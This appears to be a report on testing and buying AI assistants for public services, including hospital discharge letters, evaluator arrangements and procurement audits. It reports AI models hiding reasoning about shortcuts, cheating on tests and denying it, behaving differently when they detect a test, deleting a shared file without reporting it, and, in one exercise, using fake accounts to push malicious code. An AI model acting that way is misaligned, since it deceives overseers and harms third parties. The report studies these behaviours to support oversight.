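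Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which a penalty could affect the model's reasoning. Over the course of the run, language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and did not feed into any product, so it does not show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts.

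A hospital could cause the same problem with good intentions. Suppose its assistant sometimes guesses a missing dose and adds the note "dose inferred from an earlier letter". Doctors complain about the notes, so the integrator fine-tunes the assistant on drafts that contain none. In 100 test cases with a missing dose, the old version guesses 20 times and adds a note 18 times. The new version guesses 22 times and adds a note 14 times. The integrator reports an improvement because fewer guesses carry a note, but the number without one has risen from 2 to 8, and a tired doctor is more likely to sign those.

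The numbers are invented, but the pattern also appears in other training experiments that Kaplan reviews. Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving, and it learned to misbehave while writing innocent-looking reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. It then passed tests in chat but kept misbehaving as an agent carrying out tasks with tools.

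A buyer can guard against this by testing for the fault itself. If the trust removes the dose from the notes, any dose in the draft must be a guess, whether or not the assistant flags it. Counting complaints, warning notes or suspicious phrases measures only what the assistant reveals. The trust should also withhold some test cases from whoever makes the repair, since an integrator that has seen every case can fix those cases and leave the fault in others.

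### From the laboratory to the hospital

Most of these experiments differ too much from a public service for their percentages to be useful as forecasts. The models are often small enough for a university to afford to train. The training data is either generic or deliberately wrong, and no experiment described here used a trust's letters or a council's web pages. Researchers usually test the model without the filters that a host would add, and no doctor reads the answers before they count as failures. A rate of 16% on requests for malware and fraud doesn't mean that 16% of patients would receive a dangerous answer, because patients rarely make such requests.

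Other differences could make a real service behave worse than experiments indicate. Test questions are usually single messages, while the hospital's assistant reads long records and can move messages between queues. Models can often detect that they are being tested. Kaplan found no sign that this affected his results, but he couldn't rule it out. Researchers also measure refusals far more often than they measure whether a model marks what the notes leave out, which is the most important requirement for discharge letters.

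The experiments establish that changing a model for one purpose can have unintended effects on its other behaviour, and that the usual measures of quality may not reveal them. The developer's scores therefore cannot be used to establish how the adapted assistant behaves. If Meta had published the 0.3% that Qi and colleagues measured for Llama, the figure would have been correct for Llama but about 50 times too low for the version trained on Alpaca. A developer also tests with its own prompt, languages and reasoning setting, any of which the integrator may change.

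A fine-tuned model's behaviour can be partly predicted from the original model. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's internal response to each question to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. Their predictions accounted for only 20% to 50% of the variation, and a hospital would not have access to those internal readings. Published scores are still useful for choosing a model to start from.

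For the hospital's assistant, these changes should lead to new tests:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of any size | All four requirements, in every language that patients use, including harmful requests and legitimate ones that sound alarming |
| New model version, or a different model | The same full set |
| Reworded system prompt | The full set where software can score it; otherwise the behaviour the edit concerns, plus refusals |
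| New source of documents | Missing and contradictory information, with and without the new source |
| Compression, output format or reasoning setting | The full set, in the configuration that staff will use |
| Changed filter | Notes that the filter might block, and harmful requests |

Fine-tuning warrants the full set even when the training run is very small. Nearly all of the training described here would fall below the EU's compute threshold, yet some of it changed the models' behaviour a great deal.

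The trust should also run its cases twice on the unchanged assistant to measure its ordinary variation, a comparison Kaplan calls a null test. He cites a 2023 comparison of versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version's answers differed between runs in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases. If the hospital's assistant varies that much, a difference of 3 points after an update may be ordinary variation.

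## Tests of models and of the public services built on them

Most AI tests that reach the news examine a developer's model before any buyer has adapted it. Government institutes, outside assessors and security firms run these tests, and they have found a good deal of misbehaviour. A hospital's AI assistant combines that model with a prompt, patient notes, filters and tools, and far fewer people test the combination. Those who have tested working public services, including reporters in New York and doctors in London, mostly didn't measure how often a service failed in ways that matter. A hospital can measure this itself, though it needs thousands of cases to detect a small change in the failure rate.

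### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, tests leading models for dangerous abilities and for acting outside their instructions. Taxpayers fund it, and it publishes findings under its own name. In July 2026 it reported on tests of five models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The hospital's fourth requirement, that the assistant report its own work truthfully, prohibits hiding cheating in this way.

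A month later the institute described a more serious incident, in an exercise that required Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network with real internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

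Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 11% and 35%. The rate also covers only one kind of task, tested without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Testing without them is a sensible way to find out what a model tends to do, because a filter can hide the tendency, but the result gives a buyer no estimate of how the released product behaves with its filters on. It is more informative for a buyer whose integrator plans to relax a filter.

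Newer models behaved better in the institute's tests. XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the newer models detecting that they were being tested. Improvements from training should carry over to a hospital ward, but good behaviour that depends on detecting a test may not.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Its best-known evaluation, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round safety training), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The department presented the results as an argument for buying American, so the methods deserve close scrutiny, but presentation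 alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 points. The models tested are now well out of date. The centre could test DeepSeek's models without the company's consent because anyone can download them, but it depends on voluntary agreements with developers to test unreleased American models.

### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their offices. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and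 more limited rights to publish.

METR has published two assessments of Anthropic that show what such arrangements can achieve. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They agreed on balance, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

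METR arranged that review before it gained its new access, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In November, METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessors could still share their highest-level conclusions and disclose the redactions, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

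Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is about catastrophic harm, which it argues is less likely to come from customers' use of the models than from use inside the company. It does not cover errors such as an assistant guessing a missing dose in a hospital letter. A public buyer could easily misread "low risk" in the report as an assurance about such errors.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four groups, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's project, the shortest of the four, may be the most useful to public buyers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the group will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation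 and cheating. Buyers mostly see the results of developers' own tests, so an outside opinion on the quality of those tests would help all of them.

Six Apollo staff were to spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research complained in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers told EconoTimes that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

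Many researchers had complained from the start that the pilot fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but thinks the four groups are good choices and gives OpenAI some credit for starting the pilot without being forced to.

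Outsiders can follow the Apollo dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on a right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. A hospital trust could give the same right to anyone it hires to test an integrator's system. The supplier would not have to reveal trade secrets, and a narrow test could not be presented as a broad one.

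Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release misses risks that arise earlier inside the company, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. This argument is persuasive, and it applies equally to the organisation buying the model. Access inside the developer does not show an assessor how the buyer's staff use the model, such as whether a night doctor is signing twenty letters in an hour.

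### Who pays the assessors

METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. In an August investigation of an OpenAI security incident, it used credits worth roughly $400,000, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR can afford to refuse fees because it secured funding commitments of around $71 million in six months.

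Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. These donors attached no conditions, and Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. Still, 38% is a large share of a small organisation's income, and readers of its reports should know about these donations.

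The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such groups, has an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises it harshly, pointing out that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. Disclosure rules can close the employment gaps fairly easily, but the hope of future access is harder to remove because the developer decides whom to admit. A legal right of access would weaken that pressure, but no assessor at either company has one.

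The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, also brings in outside auditors to check companies' internal controls. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors, and presumably pay them, before the standards the auditors should apply are settled.

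Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. An auditor can establish that a company follows its own procedures, but under present methods this falls well short of certifying how a model will behave, and even further short of certifying how a hospital's customized version will behave.

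### How far models differ

Buyers can use published test results to compare models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with results on 17 sets of tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this set puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

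The rates below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The other rates come from Gray Swan.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
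| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name doesn't reliably indicate how often a model cheats. If a contract specifies only "a Google model", the integrator could switch to a cheaper one and raise the cheating rate about eightfold without breaching the contract. Requiring any replacement to meet a set test score would prevent this.

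Small gaps deserve less weight because, with 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% could come from a handful of runs. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means a buyer can't judge how closely the items resemble the work of sorting patients' messages. The company sells protection for AI systems and lists a version of an Nvidia model under its own Cygnet label, so it sometimes scores its own work. The tracker is good enough for drawing up a shortlist, though it rates models only as their developers release them.

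| Tester | Who pays | Who may publish | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The institute | The buyer's prompt, documents and tools; in the Mythos 5 exercise, release safeguards too |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | The centre | The buyer's prompt, documents, tools and filters |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with free model use from developers | METR, subject to redactions | Everything the customer adds |
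| Assessors at OpenAI | Varies; Transluce relies largely on donors | The assessors, subject to redactions and delays | Everything the customer adds, and training outside the agreed scope |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Presumably the companies | Not yet clear | Probably everything the customer adds |
| Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | The buyer's prompt, documents, tools and filters |

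### Public services under test

It took little testing to find serious faults in New York City's MyCity chatbot. The city launched it in October 2023, on Microsoft's cloud AI service, to answer questions from business owners. For The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, Lecher (2024) asked it about housing, employment and consumer law. It wrongly said that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. Ten of the outlet's staff separately asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with federal housing vouchers. The chatbot told all ten no, although landlords in New York must accept them.

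The reporters picked questions they thought might cause trouble, so their results cannot be used to estimate an overall error rate. Ten wrong answers out of ten on the voucher question are still strong evidence of a fault, because a chatbot that was wrong only half the time would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving them. An official with a list of common legal questions could have found the fault in an afternoon.

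From outside, the reporters couldn't tell whether the model, the prompt or the retrieved city web pages had caused the errors. The city could have found out, but it kept the chatbot running with stronger warnings. In January 2026, the month he took office, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced that he planned to close it. Accountability in this case came through the press and then a change of mayor, almost two years after the first report.

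The British government tested GOV.UK Chat before offering it widely. In the first experiment, in late 2023, the Government Digital Service let invited users put questions to an early version. The findings, published in January 2024, showed that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the team judged that the answers did not meet GOV.UK's standard for accuracy, and found that a few were invented. Some users also underestimated the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

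The team deserves credit for publishing a disappointing result and for continuing to test with larger groups before a full launch. Its finding about trust is also a reason to be wary of satisfaction surveys, since a user who can't recognise a wrong answer may rate it as useful. The 2023 figures predate the service's move to Claude.

AI scribes have had the largest trials in the NHS. Great Ormond Street Hospital first tried a scribe called TORTUS in simulated consultations with actors. Consultations were 26% shorter than with ordinary record-keeping, and the letters scored higher on a standard scale of quality. The hospital then led a trial across nine London sites with more than 7,000 patients. Clinicians spent 23.5% more of their time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and emergency departments saw 13.4% more patients per shift.

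Those are valuable gains, and the second trial measured them in real clinics. But none of the figures measures how often a draft left out a drug or invented a symptom. A 2025 study by TORTUS staff and clinical colleagues (Asgari and others) comes much closer. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences from notes written under 18 combinations of prompts and workflow. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45%. At the first rate, ten notes of 30 sentences each would contain four or five invented statements.

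Changing the prompts and workflow reduced the number of major errors, which supports testing the assembled product instead of the model alone. But the company had an interest in a good result, and the work took place outside routine care. A trust could repeat the method on its own letters, with doctors who don't work for the supplier.

In the United States, GSA opened USAi in August 2025 as a shared platform on which federal agencies could try models from several developers. According to reports of the launch, before admitting a model GSA checks whether it produces harmful content such as hate speech, how well it answers questions, and how well it withstands deliberate attacks. The launch announcement contained no scores, so agencies had to take the results on trust.

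A central test saves agencies from repeating the same work, and GSA has more expertise than most of them, but the test cannot cover the prompts and documents that each agency adds later. Changes to the platform also matter. After Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, GSA took Claude off USAi. Any agency that had refined a prompt on Claude had to move it to a different model, and its earlier test results no longer applied.

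The way a service connects to a model can also affect its behaviour. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported that month in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14% of answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

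Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website, so the interface may not explain the errors. Even if Anthropic is right, its explanation should worry public buyers, because integrators generally build services through that kind of interface. A council chatbot that answers questions about polling stations would then lack those safeguards. Buyers should ask the developer which safeguards apply only to its consumer product, then run their tests through the interface their own service uses.

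### How many cases a hospital needs

Suppose the trust wants to know how often its assistant fails to mark a missing medication record. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The trust wants enough cases that a clean result would be unlikely, at most a 5% chance, if the rate were as high as 1 in 1,000:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

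With no failures in about 3,000 representative cases, the trust can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A smaller test with no failures could only rule out higher rates.

| Cases, with no failures | 95% confident that the failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The acceptance test suggested earlier for a veterans' hospital requires an assistant to flag at least 49 of 50 missing records. An assistant that flags exactly 49 could still have a true failure rate of about 9%, which makes the test look less demanding. The test is also a little unfair to the supplier, because an assistant that truly misses 2% of such records would fail it about one time in four. It is still worth having because it would catch an assistant that routinely ignores gaps, but the hospital shouldn't treat a pass as proof of 98% reliability.

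Requiring a perfect score on 3,000 cases has a similar drawback. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum the trust accepts, would fail at least one case in 63% of such tests. If the trust allows one failure, it needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

Comparing two versions is harder than testing one. Suppose the old model misses 1% of gaps, and the trust wants an 80% chance of noticing if the new one misses 2%. (Statisticians call that chance the test's power.) It also wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The usual formula for the number of cases per version is:

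*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small changes take many more cases to detect. With 200 cases per version, the trust could reliably detect a rise from 1% to about 6%, but it would usually miss a doubling to 2%.

Under GSA's clause, a buyer may get as little as 15 days to try a minor new version. The software could draft 2,300 letters in a few hours, but doctors would need much longer to score them. At the Imperial evaluators' pace of ten minutes per case, one doctor would score 42 letters in a seven-hour day and take 55 working days to score all 2,300. Fifteen calendar days contain at most 11 working days, so the hospital would need five doctors scoring full-time, or ten if it hadn't already scored the old version.

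Few hospitals would spare them. Two economies make the window more realistic.

The trust can score most cases by computer. If it removes the medication record from each set of notes, a program can check whether the draft contains the required warning. Doctors then read a sample of perhaps 200 cases to check the program's scoring. This method works for missing records but less well for subtle misreadings of the notes, which a clinician still has to assess.

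It can also give both versions the same cases and count only those on which they differ. In the best case, the new model fails wherever the old one did and in another 1% of cases. About 800 cases would then be enough for the same 80% chance of detection. If the two models' failures overlap no more than they would by chance, the trust would again need about 2,300. It won't know how much they overlap until it has run the test, so it should prepare the larger set.

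Preparing the test cases before an update arrives matters more than either of these savings. A trust that starts writing them when it receives the notice will use up the 15 days before it has tested anything.

### Failures that a large test can miss

All of these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the hospital's real work. Running 200 cases 15 times each produces 3,000 results, but they mostly show how consistent the assistant is on those 200 cases, and little about how it handles kinds of notes the set leaves out.

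Failures can also cluster in a small group of patients. Suppose the assistant always drops the medication list for people whose notes come from one specialist clinic, and they make up 1 in 2,000 patients. A random set of 3,000 cases has a 22% chance of containing none of them. The trust would then correctly conclude that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, even though the assistant fails for every patient from that clinic. The trust can protect these patients by deliberately adding 100 cases from the clinic to the test, but only if someone already suspects that the clinic's notes are different. The trust is more likely to learn this from ward staff and the hospital's hazard log than from a random sample.

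Running more test cases doesn't help when the assistant behaves differently under test. A model may detect a test from an invented patient name, an unusually tidy record or the same question arriving 2,000 times in a night. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment the possibility that models detect tests more often than the company believes. A fault can also stay hidden until a particular phrase appears, or until the integrator switches off the model's reasoning. A clean result on 3,000 cases is therefore evidence only about conditions like those of the test. The trust can make its test cases harder to recognise by basing them on real, anonymised notes and sending them through the live system in small numbers among ordinary work.

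The trust can also check real letters. If a pharmacist compares 50 randomly chosen drafts a week with the original notes before the letters go out, the trust will have 2,600 cases after a year, none containing any sign of a test that could change the model's behaviour. This is slow, and the count has to start again whenever the model changes. Anthropic usually guarantees a model for only about a year after release, so the trust might collect enough letters to be confident in one version at about the time Anthropic retires it.

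## Surveys, interviews and audits of public buyers

A hospital trust that ran 3,000 test cases before accepting an assistant would be an unusual public buyer. In interviews and audits, officials describe buying AI systems without anyone specifying how they should behave. Sometimes the colleagues who should have checked a purchase learned of it only afterwards. The evidence shows fairly well how this happens but is much weaker on how often, because none of the researchers drew a representative sample of public bodies.

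### How a purchase skips review

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of everyday purchasing. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees, mostly from IT and innovation departments, in seven American cities. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates where they could get them. They found the cities through personal contacts and introductions, which skewed the sample towards large cities.

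Most efforts to reform AI purchasing add checks to the steps of a full tender. A city can ask about training data and testing in its request for proposals, mark down poor answers, and write the vendor's promises into the contract. If the city buys without a full tender, it misses these checks, even though nobody decided to omit them.

City staff described several ways to get AI without a tender:

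- paying a small sum with a government purchasing card, or signing up for a free service;
- accepting software as a donation;
- "piggybacking" on a contract that another government has already negotiated;
- using AI features that a vendor has added to software the city already has.

Cities exempt small purchases because price is a rough way to "triage risk", as one procurement director put it. But price is a poor guide to the risk of AI, because a cheap AI tool can do harm beyond its price, whereas a bad box of pencils wastes only what it cost. An employee in one city used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor, and another city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. An IT director said that his department found it hard even to learn of small technology purchases before colleagues made them.

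AI features that vendors add to existing software are hard to refuse as well as hard to notice. Six of the 19 interviewees described struggling to switch off such features in products their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because the AI notetaker made staff uncomfortable, but a city can't give up its main office software as easily.

Federal agencies take similar shortcuts. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines 13 AI acquisitions in depth. They involved 44 contracts and agreements at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration. GAO chose the 13 for variety and warns that they don't represent federal purchasing as a whole.

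The clearest documented case of a shortcut removing a safeguard comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which wanted generative AI to help local communities plan for natural disasters. It could not award a new contract before its deadlines, so it used an existing one. Officials told GAO that the terms of that contract did not let them require the vendor to test the system after the award. In another case, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot it had not requested.

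The protection a buyer gets from a purchasing shortcut depends on its terms. FEMA appears to have ordered from GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, to which GSA planned to add its AI clause in November 2026. That clause could give FEMA a right to run its own tests when it orders this way. But the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) warns that when many states and cities adopt one negotiated contract, they all go without whatever it leaves out.

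Three of the seven cities had tried to close the gap by adding an AI review separate from the tender. Such a review can also cover free and cheap tools, and it works best where every purchase passes through one system. In one city, staff built the review into the online purchasing system that employees had used for years, and were fairly confident of catching any AI that came through it. Few of the other cities had such centralised purchasing, and their IT staff often heard of a purchase only after a formal tender had begun.

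Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI without a formal tender. That is probably true if one counts tools, because so many employees use free chatbots, but interviews with 19 people can't establish a proportion. It may be false if one counts money spent or residents affected.

### What buyers ask and what vendors tell them

A tender doesn't help if the buyer asks the wrong questions. One interviewee's team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might invent answers, and inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. This purchase is among the closest in the interviews to the hospital's assistant, and the team overlooked the equivalent of the hospital's first requirement. The usual IT review covers security, ease of use and compatibility with other systems. Reviewers tend to assume that software does what its makers programmed it to do, which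 is a poor assumption for a language model.

Buyers who did ask for information often did not get it. Vendors cited intellectual property to avoid answering questions in the tender or completing a standard fact sheet. They had refused three interviewees' requests for accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. After *Bridges*, an English public body refused such figures would have to compare accuracy across groups itself or do without the product.

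When vendors did supply figures, officials didn't always know how to interpret them. A privacy manager in a large city said her department could ask for a measure of a model's accuracy but had nobody who could say what score was acceptable. Vendors also tested on their own private datasets, so a city couldn't compare one bidder's score with another's.

The effect of a review depended largely on whether the reviewer could stop the purchase. When a vendor told one technology director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she rejected the product because her city's policy required the AI reviewers' approval. In other cities the reviewers could only object, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A hospital that sets up an AI review should therefore decide at the start whether the reviewers can block a purchase.

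Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could try a system behind a vendor's paywall. Three interviewees regretted terms they had negotiated, but only after the system had caused harm. One city that was struggling to reach a vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

It was also unclear who should check the system once it was running. Vendors often provided no evaluation after launch. Four interviewees evaluated systems themselves, while seven thought that monitoring and audits were the vendor's job. If a city leaves the checking to a vendor that does none, nobody is verifying the system. Johnson and colleagues would give most of this work to the city, because a vendor has little reason to report bad results. That seems right for designing the tests and judging the answers, but a small city could still make the vendor pay for the tests.

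Federal officials described similar problems to GAO. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs said they lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing a vendor for a system that supports decisions on benefits. The Pentagon first funded Maven, a programme that uses AI to analyse imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials later found that they couldn't hold the vendors to account for weekly deliverables, and they are writing performance requirements into the next contracts. Maven is one of the few documented cases in which vague requirements weakened a buyer's control over its suppliers.

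Nearly all of this testimony comes from buyers. Johnson and colleagues interviewed no vendors, and officials whose projects disappointed have a reason to blame the supplier. But the officials also admitted their own ignorance, which makes their complaints about vendors more believable.

### Reading the contracts

Studying contracts avoids relying on self-serving memories. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate, 5.3% as transparency, 3.0% as cybersecurity, and 2.4% as fairness and accountability. They describe the dataset as "thousands" of contracts in one place and "over 1000" in another.

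The low percentages are a poor measure of how well the contracts protect the state. Suppose a contract has 80 provisions, and two of them let the state test the system at any time and suspend it immediately. That contract would score 2.5% for accountability, about the average, but would protect the state rather well. Some boilerplate is useful too, since an ordinary right to terminate for breach becomes valuable once the buyer has specified how the system must behave. A better statistic would be the share of contracts with at least one enforceable right to test.

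Kim and Kesari also draw on a collection of more than 600 state contracts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and campaign group, published in 2023. The median contract was worth about $1 million. Collections like this offer little evidence about the $5 pilots and free accounts that worried city staff. Because this one dates from 2023, it must consist largely of contracts for older kinds of AI. Some state contracts run for a decade or more, so terms that officials wrote for older software may now govern a language model that the vendor added later.

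### Counting British deals

Britain has no comparable study of contract terms. The count of more than 280 AI deals awarded without competition comes from Good Law Project, a campaign group that often takes the government to court. It used a commercial dataset in which a contract qualifies as an AI deal if its description includes a term such as "AI" or "LLM" or the name of a model such as ChatGPT.

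This method includes some contracts that involve no AI system. The largest deal in the dataset pays KPMG and Ernst & Young to train civil servants in subjects that include AI. The method also misses a £240 million contract between Palantir and the Ministry of Defence, because the description contains none of the keywords, and it excludes purchases through long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers. It might also miss a service that reaches its model through an existing cloud agreement, as GOV.UK Chat does. Good Law Project calls its figures conservative, which is probably right for the number of deals but less certain for the £500 million total, since the biggest contract is for training.

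The figures also don't show widespread rule-breaking. The law required no tender for 60% of the contracts, because they fell below thresholds that start at £207,720 for bodies such as councils. More than a third were direct awards or had no published call for competition, including a £12 million deal between the Ministry of Defence and the start-up Adarga for a military AI platform. A further 42 deals had limited competition. Nobody has checked how many of these buyers tested what they bought, so the dataset can't show whether skipping competition led to worse testing in Britain, as it seems to in American cities.

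The total is small compared with the £26 billion that the British public sector spends on digital technology each year. Government probably buys most of its AI as part of larger contracts that no keyword search would find.

### Who is in charge of buying

The £26 billion figure appears in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on digital government. The committee took written evidence and held five hearings with officials, technology companies, the NHS and outside experts. It found the data on digital spending too poor for the government to make informed decisions or hold anyone responsible. One witness, from the think tank Re:State, said officials had tried to map the spending in detail, but the work was so slow that they didn't repeat it every year.

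The MPs also thought the government was "worryingly comfortable" depending on a few large suppliers, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports that they want compulsory re-competition of contracts and a "period of over-correction". They also asked the government to use the break clause in Palantir's NHS contract and publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026.

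More competition would put buyers in a stronger position to negotiate better terms on testing. Buyers would also change suppliers more often, and after each change someone would have to work out again how the service behaves.

Britain's National Audit Office has examined the same weaknesses from inside departments. Its *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) draws on a decade of its work on digital programmes. At the time, the centre of government had 15 people managing relationships with its largest digital suppliers. The office's *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works* adds that departments often consult their digital experts too late, and that teams award contracts before they fully understand what they need when they are under pressure to deliver.

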